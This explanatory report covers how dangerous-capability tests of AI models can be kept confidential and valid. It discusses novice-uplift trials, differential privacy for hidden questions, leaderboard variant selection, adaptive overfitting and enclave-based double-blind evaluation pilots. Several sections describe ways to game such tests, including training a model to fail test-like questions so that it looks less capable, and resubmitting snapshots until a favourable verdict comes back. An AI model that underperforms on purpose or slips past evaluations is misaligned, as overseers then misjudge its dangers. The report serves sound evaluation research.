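The trial had little power for its main question. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two arms, a difference that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power to detect. The completion rate in the internet arm was only 6.6%. At that rate, they estimated the power at about 36% if models doubled the odds of completion, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and 73% if models tripled the odds.

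### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had a science background and could program, and each worked in only one condition.

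The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which is how the interval is labelled. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high, while the odds of a right answer rose about fourfold.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts. Models helped on every one of the eight sets except long-form virology, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left the models less to add.

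The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. In the computer study, a novice could copy a model's answer into a form, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. In the laboratory trial, novices had to do the physical work with cells themselves, and both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong, or not know what to ask next.

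A verdict of "above" on hidden virology questions is weak evidence that the model would help a novice in a laboratory. The evidence that it would not help is also weak, because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### Protecting participants and protecting tasks

Each record in a question-based evaluation is an item and its grade, but in the laboratory trial it is a participant, their trial arm and whether they completed the tasks. A differentially private result would therefore hide whether any one person succeeded. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's result and thinks there is a 5% chance that the last participant completed the core tasks. A release at ε = 1 could raise that estimate to at most 12.5%.

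Some participants may not want it known that they failed, and others may not want it known that they learned such skills from a chatbot. People in small demographic groups are the most exposed. The demographic table in Hong and colleagues has several cells that contain a single person. The table gives no outcomes, but a breakdown of completions by the same groups would reveal those people's results outright.

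The noise does not meaningfully protect the tasks. Replacing one task could change the outcomes of all 153 participants, so group privacy gives the task a guarantee of only 153ε. Keeping an uplift trial's tasks secret therefore depends on not publishing them. Little about the tasks in this trial was secret, since the paper describes them and their success criteria. An advisory board that included biosecurity experts approved publication.

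Keeping tasks secret is harder in an uplift trial than in an ordinary evaluation, because every participant has to read them. The computer study used some private question sets. Its participants received the questions as documents, took notes in Google Docs and could consult models from several companies. Anyone who pasted a private question into a model or a search engine sent the question to the company that ran the service. The study gave the question sets code names to discourage cheating, but a few participants still found questions from two public sets posted in full online.

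When several people answer the same questions, an evaluator may want to protect both the people and the questions. Each answer then belongs to a participant's record and to a question's record. Suppose ten people each answer the same 30 questions, and the evaluator publishes the overall share of right answers:

| What one record contains | Answers it can change | Noise at ε = 1, as standard deviation |
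|---|---|---|
| One question, answered by everyone | 10 of 300 | 4.7 points |
| One participant, answering everything | 30 of 300 | 14 points |

The larger noise protects both, and gives each question a stronger guarantee of ε = 0.33. But it would hide most differences that an evaluator might want to measure with ten people.

### Shuffling the arms

Sun and Reiter designed private tests for randomized experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a participant completed the core tasks. Their null hypothesis is Fisher's sharp null, that the treatment changed no participant's outcome. This is stricter than no effect on average, since a model could help some people and mislead as many others.

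If the sharp null is true, the nine people who completed the core tasks would have done so in either arm. Only chance put four of them in the model arm. We can therefore work out how often each split would arise if the trial drew its arms again. With n participants, n₁ of them in the model arm, and K completions in total, the probability that a of the completions fall in the model arm is

Pr(a) = C(K, a) · C(n − K, n₁ − a) / C(n, n₁).

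This is the randomization distribution. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as favourable to the models as the observed one. For n = 153, n₁ = 77 and K = 9, four or more completions fall in the model arm 75.9% of the time, which matches the p-value of 0.759 that Hong and colleagues report. The probability is 8.6% for seven or more and 1.8% for eight or more, so the model arm would have needed at least eight of the nine completions for a significant result at the 5% level.

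Adding noise directly to the p-value works badly. If nobody completes the tasks, the p-value is 1, and a single success in the model arm lowers it to 0.50. To hide changes of this size at ε = 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.7, while p-values only range from 0 to 1.

The method that Sun and Reiter prefer adds noise to the counts instead:

1. Add a random whole number to the number of completions in each arm, using the same kind of noise as in the 20-item example. Each person is in only one arm, so both counts can use the full ε.
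2. For every possible pair of true counts (a, b), work out how well it fits the noisy counts. With a prior that treats all pairs as equally likely, its weight is proportional to e^(−ε|ã − a|) · e^(−ε|b̃ − b|), where ã and b̃ are the noisy counts.
3. Calculate the exact p-value for each pair.
4. Add up the weights of all pairs with a p-value of 5% or less, as a share of the total weight.

The result is the probability, given the noisy counts, that the exact test would have rejected the null hypothesis. Steps 2 to 4 do not use the confidential data, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy they cause no further privacy loss. The method treats the group sizes and the assignment to arms as public, so it does not hide who had a model.

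There are two ways to turn this probability into a decision. The first tries to match the exact test's result. If wrongly rejecting and wrongly failing to reject are equally bad, it rejects when the probability is above one half. If it can also abstain, and abstaining is a fortieth as bad as a wrong decision, it decides only when the probability is above 97.5% or below 2.5%. After abstaining, the evaluator can use more of the privacy budget to get a second pair of noisy counts.

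The other method controls the false alarm rate. The evaluator simulates the procedure under the sharp null for every possible total number of completions, then picks a cut-off that keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level even in the worst case. In a refinement, the evaluator first uses the noisy counts to rule out implausible totals. This version was slightly more powerful in Sun and Reiter's simulations.

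In those simulations, rejections became more common as the effect, the number of participants or ε grew. The rate of abstentions puts a ceiling on power, since a test that abstains has not rejected. For a treatment that raises the success rate from 50% to 65%, the version with abstention could reject at most this often at the first attempt:

| Participants, both arms together | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
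|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 19% |
| 500 | 51% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

Even without privacy noise, the 100-participant trial in the top row would usually miss the effect. A typical result would be 32 successes out of 50 against 25 out of 50, which has an exact p-value of 0.113.

Trials can also compare how quickly people succeed. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues plot curves that rise whenever someone finishes, and where few people finish, each rise may show one person's completion date. *Differentially private hypothesis testing in survival analysis* (Hung and Yu, 2026) develops private tests for such data. Making these tests private is harder than adding noise to a count, because each person's contribution to the usual statistics depends on who else has not yet finished.

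### Four completions against five

The next table applies noisy counts to the laboratory trial only as an illustration, because Hong and colleagues published the exact counts. The standard errors are rough, because the usual formula works poorly with so few completions. The last column assumes the noise happened to leave both counts unchanged, at four and five.

| Privacy loss | Noise in the difference between arms | Total standard error | Effective sample | Probability that the exact test rejects |
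|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | none | 3.8 points | 153 people | 0% |
| ε = 1 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points | 107 people | 0.1% |
| ε = 0.5 | 5.2 points | 6.4 points | 54 people | 2.4% |
| ε = 0.1 | 26 points | 26 points | 3 people | about 23% |

At ε = 1, the noise reduces precision as much as losing 46 participants, or 30% of the trial. On 300 virology questions, the same ε was equivalent to losing only 3% of the sample. The loss is larger in the trial because there are fewer records, two counts need noise, and completions were so rare, since the same noise reduces precision more at low success rates.

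Even so, most of the uncertainty at ε = 1 was present before any noise was added. The noise increases the standard error by a fifth, which widens an interval that already ran from −9.9 to 6.9 points. With five completions in the internet arm, the model arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, and it had four. A private test at ε = 1 would therefore almost certainly have reached the same verdict as the exact test.

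For the same reason, an exact verdict of "no significant uplift" would have revealed almost nothing about the participants. The verdict would have been the same even if eight more people in the model arm had completed the tasks. The exact counts, which researchers usually want to publish, need protection much more than the verdict does.

The verdict also does not show how small an effect the trial could have detected. Sun and Reiter apply their method to ADAPTABLE, a trial of two aspirin doses in 15,076 heart patients. On the higher dose, 569 of 7,536 patients died or went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke, compared with 590 of 7,540 on the lower dose. The exact p-value is 0.746, almost the same as in the laboratory trial, so both trials get the verdict "not rejected". In the aspirin trial, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.1 to 0.6 percentage points. This rules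 out any large effect, but the laboratory trial cannot rule out that models double the completion rate.

The aspirin trial had nearly a hundred times as many people, so the private test could reach the right decision with far more privacy, at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.06 it abstained, but in Sun and Reiter's example, a second release at ε = 0.07 was enough to reach a decision.

A laboratory trial of that size is not feasible, but a moderately larger one would help. By a rough calculation, an evaluator who wants 80% power to detect a doubling of the odds from a completion rate of 6.6% needs about 315 people per arm without privacy noise, 335 at ε = 1, 390 at ε = 0.5 and more than 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Most of the expense comes from quadrupling the trial, since protecting the participants at ε = 1 then requires only about 6% more people.

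Until someone runs a trial of that size, the choice of null hypothesis matters more than the privacy noise. An evaluator who tests Fisher's sharp null presumes that the models are safe, and a trial with very few completions will almost never reject that null. If the evaluator had instead presumed that the models at least double the completion rate, the laboratory trial would not have cleared them even with exact counts, because its interval for the ratio of completion rates reaches 2.62.

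## Repeated verdicts from the same hidden questions

Hidden questions are expensive, so evaluators want to reuse them. A developer may ask for verdicts on several snapshots of a model in training, on the released version and on later updates. In an invented example, an evaluator uses a set of 100 hidden items, with a threshold of 50%, for 20 verdicts in a year. One verdict at ε = 1 needs only 1.4 items of noise, but protecting 20 is much harder.

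The privacy losses add up because each record is an item together with its answer key, so replacing one item could change the grades of all 20 snapshots. Twenty verdicts at ε = 1 each have a total privacy loss of 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, an observer could in the worst case become practically certain of a grade. Verdicts that the evaluator tells only to the developer count too, because the developer has the logged answers.

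Exact verdicts leak faster still when successive snapshots are alike. Suppose two snapshots give the same answers to 99 of the questions and differ on one. If the earlier snapshot gets "below" and the later one gets "above", the developer can deduce that the later snapshot's answer to that question is right, without knowing any other grade.

### Selecting among 27 variants

Developers also adapt to what they learn, most simply by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one with the most convenient result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site let a few developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

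To see how much luck alone could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap was well within chance, but a developer allowed to choose would have published 1069. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The paper discloses this.)

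Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of hidden questions, so this is evidence of selection rather than of leaked questions. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer that wants lighter safeguards would keep the lowest score instead of the highest. If the evaluator presumes danger and tests 27 variants whose capability is exactly at the threshold, each at a 5% significance level and with independent errors, it would wrongly clear at least one 75% of the time. This probability is lower when all the variants answer the same questions, because an unusually easy or hard set shifts all their scores together.

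### Twenty shares of one budget

To keep the total privacy loss at 1, the evaluator can give each of the 20 verdicts ε = 0.05. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 28 items. To hold the false alarm rate at 5%, the evaluator has to raise the cut-off to nearly 97 of the 100 items, and a model with a true success rate of 65% gets the verdict "above" only 11% of the time. With a single verdict at ε = 1, the same model would get "above" 90% of the time.

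Losses grow more slowly under Gaussian differential privacy, the definition that Chen and colleagues use. The evaluator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1/ε items to each count, and the total privacy loss over k verdicts is

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_k²).

Each of 20 verdicts can therefore use ε = 1/√20, or about 0.22, and needs noise of only 4.5 items. The square root appears because averaging 20 noisy counts divides the noise by √20. If the evaluator published 20 such counts for the same snapshot, a reader could average them and reduce the noise from 4.5 items to 1, the same as in a single release at ε = 1.

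| Verdicts from the same items | Noise, ordinary ε = 1 in total | Noise, Gaussian ε = 1 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 items | 1 item |
| 5 | 7.1 items | 2.2 items |
| 20 | 28 items | 4.5 items |
| 100 | 141 items | 10 items |

With noise of 4.5 items, the cut-off is 61 and the power against the 65% model is 73%. Part of this improvement comes from a weaker guarantee. The ordinary definition limits what every possible series of outputs can reveal, even a very unlikely one in which all 20 outputs point as strongly as possible in the same direction. The Gaussian definition lets such unlikely series reveal more. If an observer accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the evaluator needs a Gaussian ε of about 0.55 for the whole series to make a changed record as hard to detect as it is under the ordinary definition at ε = 1. This raises the noise to 8.2 items per verdict and lowers the power to 47%,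 still much better than 11%.

The looser definition with the small constant δ also has a rule under which losses grow more slowly, but it helps little here. With δ at one in a million and a total budget near 1, the rule improves on plain addition only for about 30 or more verdicts, according to the formula in Lyu, Su and Li (2016), *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*.

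An evaluator rarely knows in advance how many verdicts it will need or which will matter most. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) proves that the evaluator can choose each ε after seeing the earlier outputs, as long as the squares of the ε values add up to no more than the square of the total budget. For example, it could check 20 snapshots at ε = 0.15 each and have 0.74 left for the released model. The noise would be 6.7 items on each check and 1.3 items on the final verdict.

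However, fresh noise also lets developers resubmit a snapshot and choose the verdict they prefer. With noise of 4.5 items and a cut-off of 61, a snapshot that got 65 items right is judged "below" 19% of the time. A developer that could submit it 20 times would have a 98% chance of at least one "below". The evaluator can store its verdict and repeat it for an identical snapshot, but a developer can make a trivial change and call the result a new snapshot. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score without allowing retractions and set a public limit on the number of private variants, for example three at a time. Both rules would help here, and the limit would also save privacy budget.

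### Paying only when a model crosses the threshold

The sparse vector technique spends less when most of the answers are "below". In the version of Lyu and colleagues, the evaluator decides how many "above" verdicts to allow, c, and splits its budget into ε₁ for the cut-off and ε₂ for the counts. It uses Laplace noise, whose standard deviation is 1.4 times its scale. The steps are:

1. Before the first verdict, add noise with scale 1/ε₁ to the cut-off, and keep the result secret.
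2. For each snapshot, add new noise with scale 2c/ε₂ to the number of correct answers.
3. Announce "above" if the noisy count reaches the noisy cut-off, and "below" otherwise.
4. Stop after c announcements of "above".

The total privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂, however many times the evaluator announces "below".

If every verdict is "below", the total privacy loss is at most ε₁, however many verdicts there are. Replacing one item can raise each snapshot's count by at most 1, and raising the secret cut-off by 1 offsets all of these changes together. With Laplace noise, the higher cut-off is at most e^ε₁ times less likely. But a higher cut-off also makes "above" verdicts less likely. For each of these, the noise in the count may have to offset both a higher cut-off and a lower count, a difference of 2, so each "above" verdict uses its own share of ε₂.

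With one crossing allowed and a total of ε = 1, the best split gives 39% of the budget to the cut-off and 61% to the counts. The combined noise has a standard deviation of about 6 items, which is much less than the 28 from equal shares but slightly more than the sampling error of 5 items on a 100-item test near 50% accuracy. *Instance-Specific Asymmetric Sensitivity in Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a newer version with one-sided exponential noise, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 4 items.

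The 6-item figure applies to a single comparison, and a false crossing is more likely over 20 comparisons. If all 20 snapshots have counts 10 items below the cut-off, noise pushes at least one of them over it 42% of the time. With a gap of 20 items, this falls to about 4%. The evaluator draws the noise for the cut-off only once, so an unlucky draw shifts every verdict in the series in the same direction.

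The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions, including their own, and found that four did not give the privacy claimed for them. Three of the four had no finite ε. One of those three added noise only to the cut-off and left the counts exact. Suppose two snapshots got 50 and 51 items right, and replacing one item would change these counts to 51 and 50. The verdicts "below, above" are then possible for the original items but impossible after the replacement. Anyone who saw these verdicts could rule out the second set of items.

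### When most models cross

The sparse vector technique suits a capability that models have not yet reached. Once they start to reach it, the evaluator has to allow more crossings, and the noise in every comparison grows:

| "Above" verdicts allowed | Noise per comparison, ε = 1 in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 items |
| 2 | 9.3 items |
| 5 | 19 items |
| 8 | 28 items |
| 20 | 64 items |

If the technique allows eight crossings, it needs as much noise as dividing the privacy budget equally among 20 verdicts, which would let any number of them be "above". With only one crossing allowed, it would suit current models poorly on the Virology Capabilities Test with a threshold of 22.1%, because the first strong model would use up that crossing and the next would need a new budget. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) gives a case with far more comparisons,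 in which the guarantee of one published version of the technique weakens to an ε of about 450.

Starting again after each crossing, as *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes, doesn't avoid the extra noise from allowing more crossings. Two runs at ε = 0.5 each have noise of 11.8 items, compared with 9.3 for one run that allows two crossings. The evaluator could instead reverse the test so that only "below" answers use up the privacy budget, which would work well once nearly every model passes. It can't exempt both answers, so a period in which about half of the models pass uses a lot of the budget either way.

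If the developer can submit all its snapshots together, the evaluator can add much less noise by publishing a single verdict on the highest count among them. Replacing an item changes each count by at most 1, so it also changes the highest by at most 1, and noise of 1.4 items is enough at ε = 1. The cut-off has to be somewhat higher because the highest of 20 scores tends to be inflated by luck. The developer learns only whether at least one snapshot is above the cut-off, which gives it little basis for selecting among them.

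### Thresholdout and the classifier that learned nothing

Adding noise to repeated verdicts helps keep the questions hidden. It also helps keep the verdicts reliable when developers use each one to choose what to test next. That practice can cause adaptive overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of a test set without improving on new questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to prevent it. The analyst has full access to a training set, but can use the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question about an average, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout works as follows:

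1. Calculate the average on both sets, and take the difference.
2. Compare the difference with a noisy threshold, adding new noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average, which the analyst already knows.
4. If it is larger, return the holdout average with added noise, charge one unit to the budget B, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget is gone.

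This is the sparse vector technique applied to the gap between the averages of two sets. An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that these averages are close. With n records in the holdout set and a noise setting of σ, the privacy guarantee is ε = 2B/(σn).

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated training and holdout sets of 10,000 records each, with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the strongest into a classifier. With 500 attributes, this classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes. When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment,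 20 attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so its success doesn't show that the method would work with enough noise to meet the formal guarantee. A guarantee of ε = 1 with one charge needs noise of about 0.13 percentage points in the comparison on 10,000 records, but nearly 13 points on 100 items. That is about twice as much as the sparse vector technique needs for a bare verdict, partly because Thresholdout also uses some of the privacy budget to return a corrected average. An evaluator could use Thresholdout to automate SecureBio's comparison of holdout items with shared ones, but only on a much larger test.

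### How much overfitting happens in practice

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), from the same group, cites competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. Participants could submit many models to one test set during a competition, and their scores frequently fell on the fresh data at the end.

Later studies were more reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When other researchers built new versions of two heavily used image tests, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the new and old images. The ranking of models on ImageNet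 barely changed, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls deeply surprising after so much reuse.

This evidence is only partly relevant to dangerous-capability tests, because those image tests have thousands of items and their users mostly want models that also work on new images. A developer that wants the verdict "below" may not care whether its model would also fail on new questions. The number of items a test needs also depends on the kind of feedback it gives. Allouah and Duchi prove that this number grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the test reports only the best overall score so far, but can grow with the square root of the number of submissions if readers can weight many criteria in different ways. An evaluator that reuses its items should therefore prefer one combined verdict to separate verdicts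 on each topic, provided the combined verdict still answers the question.

### Valid verdicts without noise

An evaluator that only needs repeated verdicts to stay correct does not have to add noise. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and test the result. The system learns only whether the test accepted each modification. Its later modifications can therefore depend on the hidden items only through the list of past decisions, so the method counts the possible lists and divides the permitted error rate among them.

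With simple verdicts, there are few such lists. Suppose the evaluator presumes danger and stops the series as soon as it clears a snapshot. Then the only possible history before each new verdict is "not cleared" every time. An adaptive developer has no more chances than one that chose all 20 snapshots in advance, so the evaluator can divide its 5% level by 20. On the invented set, it would clear a snapshot only if it got at most 35 of the 100 items right. Over the whole series, the evaluator would have at most a 5% chance of clearing a snapshot at or above the threshold. But it would clear a harmless model with a true rate of 35% only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a single verdict.

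Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 200 rounds of automated changes to a program that classifies land by forest type, with up to eight proposals per round. With competing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitors. These tests had 2,000 or 10,000 items, which made small improvements much easier to detect than they would be with 100 items.

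The method doesn't make the items private, because its verdicts are exact. The proof also requires that the developer learn about the items only through those verdicts. If the developer hosts the model and logs the prompts, that condition fails, and so does the corresponding guarantee for Thresholdout.

### Ten items on one subject

A privacy limit on repeated verdicts protects a whole subject far less than a single item. Suppose ten of the 100 items concern the same subject and the evaluator keeps its total for the year at ε = 1. Under group privacy, the loss for the subject is then 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. To reduce the subject's loss to 1, the evaluator would have to limit each item's loss to 0.1 for the year. If that were divided equally among the 20 verdicts, each verdict would need noise of 283 items on a 100-item test.

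If two models differ only in their knowledge of one subject and consistently get different verdicts, that subject probably affects the score, which suggests that the test covers it. Noise strong enough to hide this would also make the verdicts useless.

How much harm this does depends on how specific the subject is. The Frontier Model Forum's brief treats the scientific domain of an evaluation as public, so learning that a test covers virology reveals nothing new. Learning a narrower subject may reveal which step towards a weapon the evaluator considers most important, and may help a developer lower its model's score. If the developer does this by removing the model's knowledge of that subject altogether, the model is probably safer and deserves the lower score. But training the model only to fail questions that resemble the test improves the verdict without reducing the danger. Evaluators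 can reduce the exposure by spreading questions over many subjects, so that no single subject decides the verdict, and by limiting how many closely related models a developer may submit.

### Replacing items

The traditional advice is to use fresh data for each new question. Dividing the existing items helps little on a small test. If the evaluator splits its 100 items into 20 groups of five, each group can have a verdict at ε = 1, but the noise reduces each verdict's effective sample to only two items. If the 20 verdicts instead all use the full 100 items and share the privacy budget equally, each has an effective sample of three.

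Reusing all the items looks better under Gaussian differential privacy, where the effective sample is 56, but this figure ignores adaptive overfitting. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error of repeated noisy answers to an analyst who is trying to overfit. For 100 items, 20 answers and 95% confidence, the bound's tightest margin is about 125 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The paper also presents a method that checks proposed answers against a second hidden set, but in simulations it beat splitting the data only with about 2,000 records or more.

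The evaluator can also write new items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a private test set and refreshing benchmarks regularly. A new item has taken part in no earlier verdicts, so it starts with its full privacy budget. If the evaluator replaces the oldest items on a fixed schedule, it needs to share each item's budget only among the verdicts that use it:

| Items replaced before each new verdict | Verdicts per item | ε per verdict | Noise | Items needed for 20 verdicts |
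|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.05 | 28 items | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 7.1 items | 480 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.8 items | 1,050 |
| All 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 items | 2,000 |

Replacing a fifth of the items each time cuts the noise by three quarters, but requires 380 more expert-written questions over the year. New items also differ in difficulty, and if they are slightly harder, a more capable model may get "below" where its predecessor got "above". The evaluator can check for this by running older models on the new items, which uses no privacy budget if the results stay confidential and don't influence what it publishes. If it adjusts the cut-off to match, the adjustment needs its own noise because it depends on confidential grades. Replacement also does little to protect information about a subject that the test keeps covering, because each new question on that subject adds to what the verdicts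 reveal about it.

For a capability that few models have reached, the evaluator can combine replacement with the sparse vector technique. It keeps the same 100 questions while the verdicts are "below" and writes a new set after the first "above", which uses up the old set's budget. The number of new questions then depends on how often models cross the threshold rather than on how many snapshots developers submit.

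## Evaluating inside a hardware enclave: the Gemini pilot

An evaluator could keep its questions out of a developer's logs by running the model itself. The developer would then have to hand over one of its most valuable secrets, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights so that it could keep its test secret.

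In August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which two organisations tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated Google and the evaluators. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

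### How a chip proves what it runs

Although the enclave's memory is encrypted, the software inside it works with the decrypted prompts and could send them out. An evaluator therefore needs proof of exactly which software is running. The proof uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string.

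1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. This is called measurement.
2. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed list is called an attestation report.
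3. Each party checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and uploads its files only if they all match.

The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave created when it started. Files encrypted with this key can be opened only inside that enclave.

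A matching hash is useful only to someone who knows which source code produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer to have a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same program and hash. The chip's lowest-level code is closed source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for it. If the other layers are sound, a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to read the data or fake the result.

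### The run on Gemini

Each side should approve the other's code before the enclave runs it, but the code may contain trade secrets. PySyft therefore lets each side redact parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the redacted parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. The only privilege this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
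2. Both parties request the attestation report and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to develop against.
4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and evaluation code, all through encrypted connections.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and sends its approval to the enclave.
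6. The enclave runs the code once it has both approvals.
7. It sends the results to whichever parties the two sides chose in advance.

The pilot used one a3-highgpu-1g virtual machine on Google Cloud. Intel's TDX technology encrypted its main memory, and the model ran on a single 80 GB NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) in confidential mode. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, part of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Both sets test whether a model gives harmful responses, not whether it crosses a capability threshold, but a capability test could use the same set-up.

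The paper's diagram of the framework shows the enclave sending aggregate metrics to the evaluator, but in AVERI's run the responses themselves left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI staff decrypted and graded them. The paper does not report a score or the number of prompts, and it does not mention adding noise to the output. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can keep their inputs secret from each other, but it was not designed to limit what a published result reveals.

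### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot also did not fully follow its own framework. Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them all with open-source ones would take too much engineering. So AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions could not cover all of it. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted the set-up.

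Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because each build takes a private signing key as an input, though Google publishes the system's source code and the expected hashes. The pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

These gaps matter more because Google was also the cloud provider. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company has little reason to conspire with a chip manufacturer against its own customer. But in the pilot, the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from another part of the company that ran the cloud. The set-up makes it much less likely that prompts end up in training data by accident, but it protects less well against a developer that deliberately tries to read them. Renting the enclave from a different company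 and having someone else verify the report would help.

### GPT-2 and five rows of biology questions

A 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined used a third company's cloud, Microsoft Azure. Its enclave combined an H100 with AMD's memory encryption, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation services. But neither side used real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the public dataset CAMEL-bio for the institute's questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model.

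Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Two years later, the Gemini team still found legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time. It also notes that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a slow approval process could use up much of the testing time.

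### What the encryption costs

The Gemini paper puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not the pilot itself. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) did measure the overhead in *TRUCE*, which presents an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India for testing models on private benchmarks. The platform lets the two sides choose whom to trust: the model's owner, the benchmark's owner, a third party, an enclave's hardware, or nobody.

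The last option is secure multiparty computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange encrypted messages to compute the result jointly. Neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer, but both must know the model's architecture, and the most efficient versions assume that both follow the protocol.

| Model | Ordinary H100, per sample | H100 enclave | Multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|---|
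| BERT-Base | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 seconds |
| Airavata | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 seconds |
| Llama2-7B | 53.0 ms | 53.5 ms | 12.3 seconds |

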